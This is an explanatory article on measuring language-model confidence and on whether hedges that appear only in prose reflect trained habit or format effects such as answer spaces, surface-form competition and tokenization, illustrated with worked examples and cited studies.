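# When a Language Model Hedges Only in Prose: Trained Hedging or a Legitimate Effect of Format

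## How a model's confidence is measured, and the inference in dispute

People who use chat assistants want to know how far to trust an answer, and the large language model behind an assistant can give several signs of its confidence. It may word a reply cautiously, give a percentage if the user asks for one, or pick an option from a list. Because the model writes by predicting what text comes next, researchers with access to it can also compute a score from the probabilities behind its words. These signs often conflict. In the conflict discussed here, a model hedges in prose by writing "possibly X", but shows high confidence in X when the question comes in another form. One explanation is that the hedge is a habit of phrasing from the later stages of training and carries no information about the model's confidence.

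### One question in four formats

Suppose someone in England describes a small, round, brown garden bird with a short, upright tail and asks a model what it is. The table shows four ways of getting an answer, with invented replies and figures.

| Format | What the model receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged prose | The question alone | "It is possibly a wren." |
| Stated number | The question and a request for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 | Wren, 90 |
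| Choice among options | The question and four lettered options: wren, robin, blackbird, swift | Probability 0.97 on the letter for wren |
| Repeated sampling | The question alone, ten times over | Wren nine times, dunnock once |

A reader who saw only the hedged sentence would check a field guide, but one who saw only the 0.97 would not, even though both come from the same model and concern the same bird. The dunnock, another brown garden bird, came up in the samples but is missing from the list of options, so the 0.97 measures the wren only against three birds that fit the description rather badly.

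### How researchers get a score out of each format

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Token confidence is any score that researchers compute from these probabilities.

The simplest case is a lettered list. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models questions with the options printed underneath and read off the probability of each letter. One letter is one token, so nobody has to decide how to combine several. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, turned the model's raw scores *z* for the option tokens into probabilities with the softmax function:

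$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum includes only the listed options, so the results add up to one no matter how little probability the model gave to the list as a whole.

An answer of several tokens needs a rule for combining them. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where *x* is the prompt and the *y*'s are the *n* tokens of the reply:

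$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\right)^{1/n}$$

Without the root, a reply would score lower merely for being long. Even with it, the score combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. If a model gives "Eurasian" a probability of 0.2 and then "wren" 0.95, the answer "Eurasian wren" scores about 0.44, though most of the remaining 0.8 may have gone to plain "wren". Kadavath and colleagues printed the options because paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would otherwise split the probability of a single answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answer fixed and found that its token score also changed with the text before it.

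Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study of the method, covers both numbers such as "61%" and phrases such as "medium confidence". In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. A reply can contain both a high number and a hedge. In a sample they print, the model chose option D, gave it 90%, and added in brackets on the same line that it might have misread the question.

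A test can also require a model to act on its confidence by choosing whether to answer or pass. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) offered small Qwen2.5 models one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average. The score-maximising policy is therefore to answer only when *p* is above two thirds.

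To measure sampling agreement, Xiong and colleagues asked the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculated the share of new answers that matched the original. Exact matching fails on longer replies because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped ten samples by meaning, putting two replies together if each implied the other. They computed the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, where *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. If *p*(*c*) is the group's share of the replies and the logarithms are natural, nine replies of "wren" and one of "dunnock" give an entropy of about 0.33. Ten replies of "wren" would give zero, and ten different birds would give about 2.3.

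Low entropy does not mean the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect an error the model makes consistently. Samples can also vary and still all be wrong. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, although the correct answer is 1.

Confidence is harder to measure in prose, because someone has to decide how much doubt a phrase expresses. Tao and colleagues used a second language model for this. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had two human raters sort replies into three levels: "hedged" for wording like "I think" or "might", "qualified" for "likely" and for plain statements, and "assertive" for "definitely". The raters agreed only moderately at first (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.498),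 but reached full agreement after re-reading the definitions and scoring the replies again. Another team might well separate "likely" from plain statements.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

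$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination, a separate property, is how consistently a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

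A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated (ECE 0), but its AUROC is 0.5, so its stated confidence doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. A second model states 90% on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, and states 30% on the other fifty and gets 15 right. It also has 60 right answers and an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is about 0.81. If it stated 99% instead of 90%, and 95% instead of 30%, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but its ECE would rise to 0.37.

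Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) made the same point in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating an estimator that always outputs 0.5 and has an ECE of 0.00. Real models come close to this. On questions where Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of score, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the average success rate, but it separated right from wrong answers about half as well. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded carried a little information about errors, with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%.

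Two formats can rank questions alike but use different parts of the scale, so lower scores in one format don't necessarily show that the model is less confident there. With a cutoff at 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues counted 90 cases of "excessive hedging", meaning low stated confidence beside high sampling agreement, and only 9 of the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence of needless caution, because the stated scores, after rescaling to fit observed accuracy, never crossed 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Hardly any answer could therefore count as confidently stated. Without the cutoff, the average difference between the two scores was −0.006.

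### Base models and post-training

To make an assistant, developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one openly published family of models. The base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then made the assistants using supervised finetuning on example replies, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Instruction tuning is training on examples of instructions and good replies, though many studies call any post-trained model "instruction-tuned". Studies disagree on whether post-training makes confidence scores better or worse.

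*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its knowledge in base training and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Hedging looks like a clear example of style, so on this view post-training could add a hedge without changing what the model knows.

### The inference and its rivals

Written out, the inference from prose-only hedging to trained hedging has four steps.

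1. In reply to an open question, the model hedges: "possibly X".
2. In other formats, the same model shows high confidence in X.
3. Those other formats show what the model believes.
4. So the hedge does not report the model's confidence, and post-training put it there.

"Believes" is shorthand here, and using it assumes that the model has some internal estimate of how likely X is. The format of an answer can affect how accurately it conveys that estimate.

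Anyone can check the first two steps with the methods above. The third is an assumption, and it would be easier to accept if the other formats agreed with each other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence on the same items and found the stated figure 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, models that had stated a confidence of 90 or more still declined to answer 26.8% of the time when a wrong answer would lose them points, although a 90% chance of being right, taken at face value, calls for answering every time. Anyone who rejects the confidence expressed in prose in favor of another measure therefore has to choose which measure to trust and justify the choice. Zhang and colleagues decline to choose. They treat token probabilities as one channel to compare with another, and warn against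 taking them for the model's true uncertainty.

Step 4 combines two claims, one about what the hedge indicates and one about where it came from. A hedge could be unrelated to what the model knows without being a product of post-training. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested models not trained on human preferences, including GPT-2 and a model of Classical Chinese. None expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The Classical Chinese model produced its expressions of doubt on familiar topics, where its training text had supplied templates for them. These models are weak by current standards, but the results show that imitating human text is enough to produce hedges unrelated to knowledge. Preference training may even reduce hedging, since *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human annotators are biased against expressions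 of uncertainty.

Three rival explanations also fit steps 1 and 2. Hedges may follow human norms of politeness and caution, so that "possibly" softens a claim without lowering its probability. The formats may cover different sets of answers. For example, a wren may be one of four listed birds in one format, while in another the alternatives include every small brown bird in England. Finally, the choice of tokens and the wording of the prompt may change what the score measures, even when the answer stays the same.

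The dispute affects whether a reader should act on the hedge in a reply or on the model's measured confidence. If "possibly" is just a habit, it makes sense to ignore it and look for a better measure. But "possibly" was the better guide if the high confidence figure came from a short list of poor alternatives.

The problem is harder when an overseer cannot check the answers, as with forecasts or a superhuman chess program's evaluations of positions. For such cases, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes giving the model related inputs and looking for outputs that cannot all be right. Suppose a model writes "possibly X" in a report and enters 95% for X on a form. The overseer has found an inconsistency worth pursuing if the hedge reports doubt, but not if it is only a courtesy. A hedge that avoids commitment is more troublesome because "possibly X" is compatible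 with almost any later statement about X, which leaves a consistency check very little to detect.

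## What disagreement between formats can and cannot show in principle

"Possibly X" in prose and a high number elsewhere may not be two answers to the same question. Each reply depends on the event in question (such as the bird being a wren), the network's computation about that event, how the result is turned into a word or digits, and the aim of the reply. That aim may be to inform a reader, avoid blame or score points on a test. A change in any of these four things can make the replies differ even if the model is equally sure both times.

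### From the question to the reply

The event is the easiest of these to change by accident. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) treats a question as a partition, a set of answers that exclude one another and together cover every open possibility. In the paper's example, Latif has offers from four law schools, and past applicants with the same offers chose Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a sensible guess if the question is where Latif will go, but "no" is the sensible guess if the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, because the chance is only 38%. Someone can give both answers without changing their mind. A researcher who turns an open question into a yes-or-no question can get the same reversal from a model.

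A model produces all the formats with the same network, but it may use different computations for each. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found that the network evaluates an answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the next token position, and retrieves it when prompted for a confidence. When they copied the stored activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The stored evaluation also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. A stated confidence and a token score can therefore differ because they reflect different quantities. The answers in these experiments contained no hedges, so the results do not show whether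 the model uses the same stored evaluation when it writes "possibly".

Token scores and samples also depend on the researcher's choices. In Kim and Kang's measurements, the preceding text moved the average token score of the same answers from 0.149 to 0.732. Samples depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws each token. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns a 60–40 split into 69–31. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that researchers can avoid this distortion by keeping the temperature at 1 and sampling from the full distribution. They add that there is still no good account of why how often a model gives an answer should match its confidence in that answer.

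If two formats differed only in scale, they would still put the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, and the decision to answer or pass. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two formats order the questions identically, and had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision. A difference in scale alone would not produce correlations this low. But 13,121 of the 15,000 stated numbers were 90 or higher, which left little order to compare, so the low correlations don't show where the formats differ.

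A speaker whose confidence and vocabulary are fixed can still choose between wordings. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes this with a "double triangle". As Ulmer (2024) explains in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, the double triangle shows that an input can have several meanings and each meaning can have several wordings. Ulmer notes that people also choose expressions of uncertainty to be polite, or to suit a difference in power or an uncooperative listener. A box that accepts only a percentage leaves much less room for these aims than a sentence does.

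### Three honest disagreements

In the following examples, with invented numbers, the model has one consistent set of probabilities and reports it honestly, but its reports still seem to conflict.

**A short list.** Suppose a model, when it has to name a bird without any options, gives X a probability of 0.45. A test then lists X with three other birds, to which the model gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and requires a choice. The four probabilities add up to 0.55. If the model keeps their proportions, the probability of X becomes

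$$P(X \mid \text{list}) = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{list})} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

The remaining 0.45 is the probability that the bird is not on the list. "Possibly X" fairly describes a probability a little under one half, and 82% is the probability of X if the right bird is one of the four. The effect would be larger if the alternatives were less likely. An answer with a probability of 0.10 would rise to 0.91 if the other three had a combined probability of 0.01.

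The 0.82 is reasonable because people who write exam questions normally put the right answer among the options, so the list itself is evidence. A researcher would be mistaken to treat 0.82 as the model's actual confidence in X on the open question. Adding a fifth option, "some other bird", would return X to 0.45.

In this calculation, X is nine times as probable as its nearest rival both before and after the list appears. Real models can change that ratio. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that, in a model called Jev, options with almost no probability changed the odds between the others. A typical shift would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. People have a related bias. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, they seem to start from equal probabilities for all the events on a list and end up too close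 to them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. If a model had picked up this bias from human text, a list of four options would pull X down toward 0.25, which would make prose-only hedging harder to observe.

**Several names for one answer.** Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "surface form competition", also the title of their paper, for the way paraphrases of one answer take probability from one another. One of their questions asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model may put far more probability on "bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed. In another example, GPT-3 was asked to choose the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA"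 a higher score than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Suppose a model gives "wren" a probability of 0.50, "Eurasian wren" 0.25 and "a wren" 0.15, and leaves 0.10 for other birds. The first three answers name the same bird, so its total probability is 0.90, and a lettered list of options would give a score near that. This split between wordings explains why the two scores differ, but it doesn't justify "possibly" in the prose answer, which is too weak for 0.90. A researcher who looked only at the score for the string "wren" would conclude that "possibly" matches 0.50 and miss the unnecessary hedge.

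Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when missing wordings can change which option comes first. Let *m* be the total probability on the listed options, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the probabilities of the best and second-best. Missing wordings cannot change the winner if

$$1 - m < p_1 - p_2.$$

If a model puts 0.55 on one option and 0.35 on another, the unlisted 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so the first option stays ahead even if all the unlisted probability belongs to the second. The short list above doesn't guarantee this, since 0.45 is unlisted and the gap is only 0.40. Without the stipulation that the unlisted 0.45 belonged to other birds, a researcher would have to check where it went. If it went to other names for X, the model gives X 0.90 and "possibly" understates its confidence.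 If it went to other names for the runner-up, the runner-up has 0.50 and X is not the model's best answer.

Printing the options in the prompt removes most of this competition, but a model can put a high total probability on the options without knowing the answer. On a broad exam test, the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied put an average of 67% of their probability on the listed answers when shown the list without the question. Holtzman and colleagues instead divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". That makes rare wordings easier to compare with common ones, but the result can exceed 1, so it is a score for ranking options rather than a probability.

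Hedges raise a further difficulty because they compete with direct answers for probability. Keeling and Street imagine a model that, when asked a yes-or-no question, gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably". Adding up synonyms doesn't help, since "probably" is neither a yes nor a no. A common remedy is to count only "Yes" and "No" and rescale. If "No" had 10%, the score for "Yes" would be 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88. This score leaves out hedged replies, so it cannot be neutral evidence about whether the model should have hedged. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the 70% and the 12%, because the 12% is the probability of writing "probably", a word that itself expresses a degree of confidence.

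**One hedge over several claims.** A paragraph in answer to the bird question might identify the species, the sex, the song and the likely nest site. If the model gives each of the four claims 0.9 and they are independent, the probability that all are true is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

An opening such as "I may have some of this wrong" is then appropriate, because the chance of at least one error is about one in three. The model's confidence on a separate test question about the species would still be 0.9. If the claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are right could be anywhere from 0.6, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 0.9, if the claims were always right or wrong together. A general warning is reasonable near 0.6 but less so near 0.9.

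This example supports a warning about the whole paragraph, but not "it is possibly a wren", which hedges a single claim with a confidence of 0.9. A study that counts hedges per reply and compares the count with confidence in a single fact would treat both hedges the same way.

These examples show that honest reports can conflict, but not that real models hedge only in prose for these reasons. To rule these reasons out, a researcher could keep the alternatives the same across formats, add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, and match each hedge to the claim it qualifies. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from the computation, the mapping or the aim, with trained hedging as one of several possible causes.

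### Where a hedge came from and whether it carries information

Step 4 of the inference makes two claims, one about where a hedge comes from and one about what it indicates, and they need different evidence. A hedge may come from the human text that a base model imitates, from post-training, or from the measurement, as when an annotator counts a polite "I think" as doubt. Testing whether hedges carry information requires comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong.

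Post-training can produce informative expressions of doubt. Keeling and Street describe engineering work that trains models to attach calibrated probabilities to their assertions, and these probabilities would be useful because of the training. Hedges that a model learns from human text can also be uninformative, as with the Classical Chinese model in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. Evidence that post-training added a hedge therefore does not show whether the hedge reflects the model's uncertainty.

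A model's hedges can also have mixed origins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model gets 60% of questions right and hedges on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Its hedged answers are then wrong 77% of the time and its plain answers 27% of the time. Post-training then teaches the model to add hedges to a random half of its plain answers. Hedged answers are now wrong 48% of the time, while plain answers are still wrong 27% of the time because the random hedges were added to right and wrong answers at the same rate. Most of this model's hedges come from post-training and carry no information about errors, but a reader who ignored all hedges would miss that hedged answers are still wrong more often than plain ones.

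Even an informative hedge might not report the model's own confidence. Keeling and Street quote a warning from earlier research that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. They also raise a debunking argument against self-reports. Models learn to imitate human language, so a model's statement of confidence can be explained without assuming that the model has any confidence. This argument is no more a reason to dismiss a hedge than to dismiss a stated number, because a model learned to write both "possibly" and "90%" from text and later training.

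### How far the pattern moves the odds

A supporter of the inference could accept all this and reply that prose-only hedging is still evidence for trained hedging, even if it is not proof. That is correct, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *D* be the observation of prose-only hedging, *T* the hypothesis of trained hedging and *F* the hypothesis of a format effect. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}.$$

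Suppose the pattern would appear with probability 0.8 under trained hedging and 0.6 under a format effect. These numbers are invented, but a value as high as 0.6 is plausible because an open question and a short list nearly always have different answer spaces. If the two explanations start out equally likely, observing the pattern multiplies the odds of trained hedging by 4/3, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.57. To raise it to 0.90, the pattern would have to be nine times as likely under trained hedging as under a format effect. If politeness is a third possible explanation, under which the pattern has probability 0.7, and all three start out equally likely, the probability of trained hedging rises only from 0.33 to 0.38.

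Testing a thousand more questions with the same pair of prompts would measure the size of the disagreement very precisely but add little evidence about its cause. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 4/3, would raise the probability of trained hedging from 0.50 to 0.95. But observations from the same pair of prompts are not independent in the way this calculation needs. If a list of weak alternatives inflates the confidence score on one question, the same design will probably inflate it on the others.

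An observation is stronger evidence when the two hypotheses predict it with different probabilities. Suppose a researcher offers the model the same alternatives in both formats, and the disagreement would persist with probability 0.7 under trained hedging but only 0.1 under a format effect (invented numbers again). If it persists, the probability of trained hedging rises from 0.57 to 0.90. If it disappears, the probability falls to 0.31. This calculation assumes that only one hypothesis is true, but both may be. A model could have a trained habit of hedging and also be given a badly chosen list of alternatives, in which case matching the alternatives would remove only part of the disagreement.

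### Five tests

A researcher can make the prose question and the list allow the same answers by adding "some other bird" to the list, or by asking for a prose answer about only the four listed birds. If the hedge and the high score both remain, a difference in alternatives did not cause the conflict.

Comparing the post-trained model with its base model can help show where the hedge came from, but the comparison can fail because the base model doesn't use the full scale. The 7B base model that Ghosh and colleagues tested replied in a valid format at least 99% of the time, but it used almost only CERTAIN and NO_IDEA, so they had to abandon the comparison. Politeness also complicates the result, because a model can learn politeness norms from human text or from people's preferences in post-training. In the second case, politeness and trained hedging predict much the same difference from the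 base model.

A change of audience should affect hedges that serve a social purpose, but not the model's confidence in the fact. A change of stakes is harder to interpret. When errors would do more harm, an honest adviser may want a higher probability before dropping a word like "possibly", so extra hedging could be a sensible response to the higher stakes.

To refit the meaning of the words, a researcher collects a model's uses of "possibly" and finds the share that were right, or the average numerical confidence the model states alongside them. That figure then replaces the dictionary meaning. The fit needs careful testing. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the correlation between stated confidence and a score read from the model's internal activity was 0.09. It rose to 0.83 after they rescaled the scores separately for each combination of model and task. Most of the rise came from differences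 in difficulty between the combinations, since both scores were now higher on easy tasks and lower on hard ones. The test of refitted hedges should therefore be whether they agree with the other format within a single task, on questions not used in the fitting.

Checking whether hedges predict errors is the most direct test of their use to a reader, but question difficulty can distort this test too. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on how easy each question was, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. A model that hedged on every hard question would do well in the same way, even if it could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Comparing hedges on right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty.

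The table gives the predictions of each explanation acting alone.

| Test | Trained hedging | Politeness and caution | Different answer spaces | Tokens and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the answer space | Disagreement stays | Disagreement stays | Disagreement shrinks or disappears | Disagreement may stay |
| Compare the base model | Base model hedges less, or its hedges follow its uncertainty better | Base model hedges in a similar way if the norms came from human text | Base model shows a similar disagreement | Disagreement varies with the prompt in both models |
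| Change the audience or stakes | Hedges change little | Hedges change, while confidence in the fact does not | Little change | No more change than other rewordings cause |
| Refit the meaning of the words | "Possibly" goes with the same confidence as a plain statement | "Possibly" gets a higher value and the disagreement shrinks | The fitted value depends on which answers the list contains | The fitted value depends on the prompt and the scoring rule |
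| Check whether hedges predict errors | Barely or not at all | Weakly, because hedges also follow the social setting | Yes, on the open question | They can, because the fault lies in the other score |

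## Experiments that keep the question and change the measurement

If a reader takes "possibly" to mean a probability of about 0.5, whether the hedge conflicts with the model's token confidence depends on the token score. A researcher can change that score substantially without changing the question or the answer, and Kim and Kang measured by how much. Other experiments vary the tokens that label the options, the scale on which the model states a number, the alternatives it rates, or how much it reasons before answering.

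### The same answer after different text

Kim and Kang tested five open post-trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of short-answer questions, for 20 pairings of model and dataset. Each model wrote an answer and the probability that it was right. When they computed the answer's token score, they changed only the text in front of the answer and kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label the same.

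A chat model receives its input as user and assistant turns. The table shows the token score's average ECE and AUROC in each of the three contexts.

| Context | User's turn | Assistant's turn | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | The question, then "Answer:" | The answer | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | The question alone | "Answer:", then the answer | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | A request for a short best guess and the probability that it is correct, then the question | "Guess:", then the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

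The models originally wrote their answers in the "Guess:" slot. The stated probability never changed, so its AUROC was 0.702 in every row. It ranked answers better than the token score did in the bare context but worse than the token score did in the "Guess:" slot.

To compare the two scores within each pairing, Kim and Kang defined the gap as

$$g = M(\text{stated confidence}) - M(\text{token confidence}),$$

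where *M* is ECE or AUROC. In the bare context the gap had an average size of 0.304 in ECE. Moving to the "Guess:" slot shifted it by 0.287, nearly its whole size. In AUROC the shift was larger than the gap, 0.189 against 0.145. The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 pairings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. The better score flipped in eight pairings under each measure, counting only those where the intervals in both contexts excluded zero.

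The nearly equal ECE values in the table come from opposite errors. Token scores averaged 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. The bare-context scores were below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings, and the "Guess:" scores were above it in all 20. Which context looked better calibrated therefore depended on accuracy. The "Guess:" slot looked better in eight out of ten pairings when accuracy was above one half, and in none when it was below. AUROC avoids this problem because it ignores the level of the scores. It was higher in the "Guess:" slot in every pairing, so the context had changed which answers scored higher than others.

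These levels affect what we can infer from prose-only hedging, because "possibly" looks needlessly cautious next to a token score of 0.732 but overconfident next to 0.149. A researcher could make the pattern appear or vanish by choosing where to read the score, and published studies differ on this choice. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies that compare stated confidence with a score based on probabilities or samples. Nine obtained that score with a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six with one that did.

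### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Answer:" and "Guess:" slots differ in several ways at once, so Kim and Kang built the prompt in stages and tested both markers at each stage.

| User's turn | Mean token score after "Answer:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
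| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the change came with the request for a short guess, before the prompt mentioned confidence. With "Guess:" as the marker, adding the request for a probability raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changed AUROC. The size of each step depends on the order of the edits, so the steps in the table are not fixed shares of the total shift.

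A likely reason, which the experiment did not isolate, is that the short answer competes with other ways to begin the reply. After a bare question, a model may begin with a full sentence or an explanation, which leaves less probability for the short answer. An instruction to give only a short guess removes most of these alternatives. A low score in the bare context would then reflect uncertainty about how to begin the reply, and would not support "possibly".

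The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When the models saw lettered options and every prompt asked for a letter, the average shift fell to 0.071 in ECE and 0.043 in AUROC, and the score with the higher AUROC was always the same one. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounted for most of the ECE shift. So a lettered list makes the token score more stable, but it also limits the possible answers, which can raise an answer's probability, as in the earlier example where it rose from 0.45 to 0.82.

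Larger models were no more stable. In Qwen2.5-72B, the largest that Kim and Kang tested, ECE shifted by 0.337 and AUROC by 0.288. Base models shifted less, by 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and the token score ranked answers better in the "Guess:" slot in only nine of 20 pairings. These results are only weak evidence that post-training makes token scores more sensitive to instructions. Base models often ignored the requested format, and three of the five gave usable replies to fewer than 40% of the questions. Those three also had no chat template, so their contexts differed from those of the post-trained versions.

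The rule for marking answers also affected the results. On the three datasets where the comparison made sense, Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule, which accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it, to exact matching. Average accuracy fell by 0.106. In the bare context, this brought accuracy closer to the low token scores and changed the ECE gap by 0.181. In the "Guess:" slot, both scores were already too high, so both became worse calibrated by about the same amount and the gap changed by only 0.005.

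### What stated confidence responds to

A model's stated confidence can also be fragile, so it isn't a safe substitute for token scores. Kim and Kang tested it by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. When a trivia answer had several accepted spellings, models gave the dataset's preferred form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. The preferred form was also the one the models usually wrote.

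Across all datasets, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They gave it less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The models could recognise an answer of the wrong kind, since their average confidence was 0.183 when the researchers supplied the answer to an unrelated question.

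A stated 90% therefore shows that the model finds an answer suitable for the question, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. If the reply also contains "possibly", the number is not enough reason to dismiss the hedge.

### A space before the option letter

Such problems can arise even with lettered options, where each answer is a single token, because the letter can be one of two tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025), named after the space between "Answer:" and the letter, examined the effect of choosing one or the other. Its example question asks for the most common natural form of silicon, and the fourth option is "D. Oxide". With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the steps are as follows.

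1. In the list of options, "D" stands at the start of a line, and the tokenizer turns it into token 35.
2. In the line "Answer: D", the tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter. The result is token 423, which stands for a space followed by D. The model has learned a separate representation for each token.
3. If the researcher ends the prompt at the colon, the natural next token includes the space. The researcher compares the probabilities of the four tokens that combine a space with A, B, C or D.
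4. If the researcher types a space after the colon, that space becomes a token of its own. The researcher then compares the four letters without spaces.

The two completed lines look identical on a screen. Using the letters without spaces might help the model match them to the list of options, where the same tokens appear. Using the letters with spaces fits the model's training text better, because the tokenizer normally splits the line that way.

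Using the letters with spaces raised accuracy for all 15 models on MMLU, a large exam-style test, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.005. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.017. But calibration got worse for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.049.

The ranking at the top changed too. Without the joined space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With it, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. Joining the space also raised Qwen's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on one of the five other datasets. The option with the highest probability must have changed on at least 11.7% of those questions, so the space can affect which answer a model appears to favor as well as how confident it appears.

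Numbered options serve as a control because the tokenizer splits a space from a digit, so "Answer: 1" ends with the same token under either method. With options numbered 1 to 4, *Mind the Gap* found identical accuracy and ECE for Llama 3.1 8B. The original difference between the methods persisted when the researchers shuffled the options or added worked examples. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but calibration still improved.

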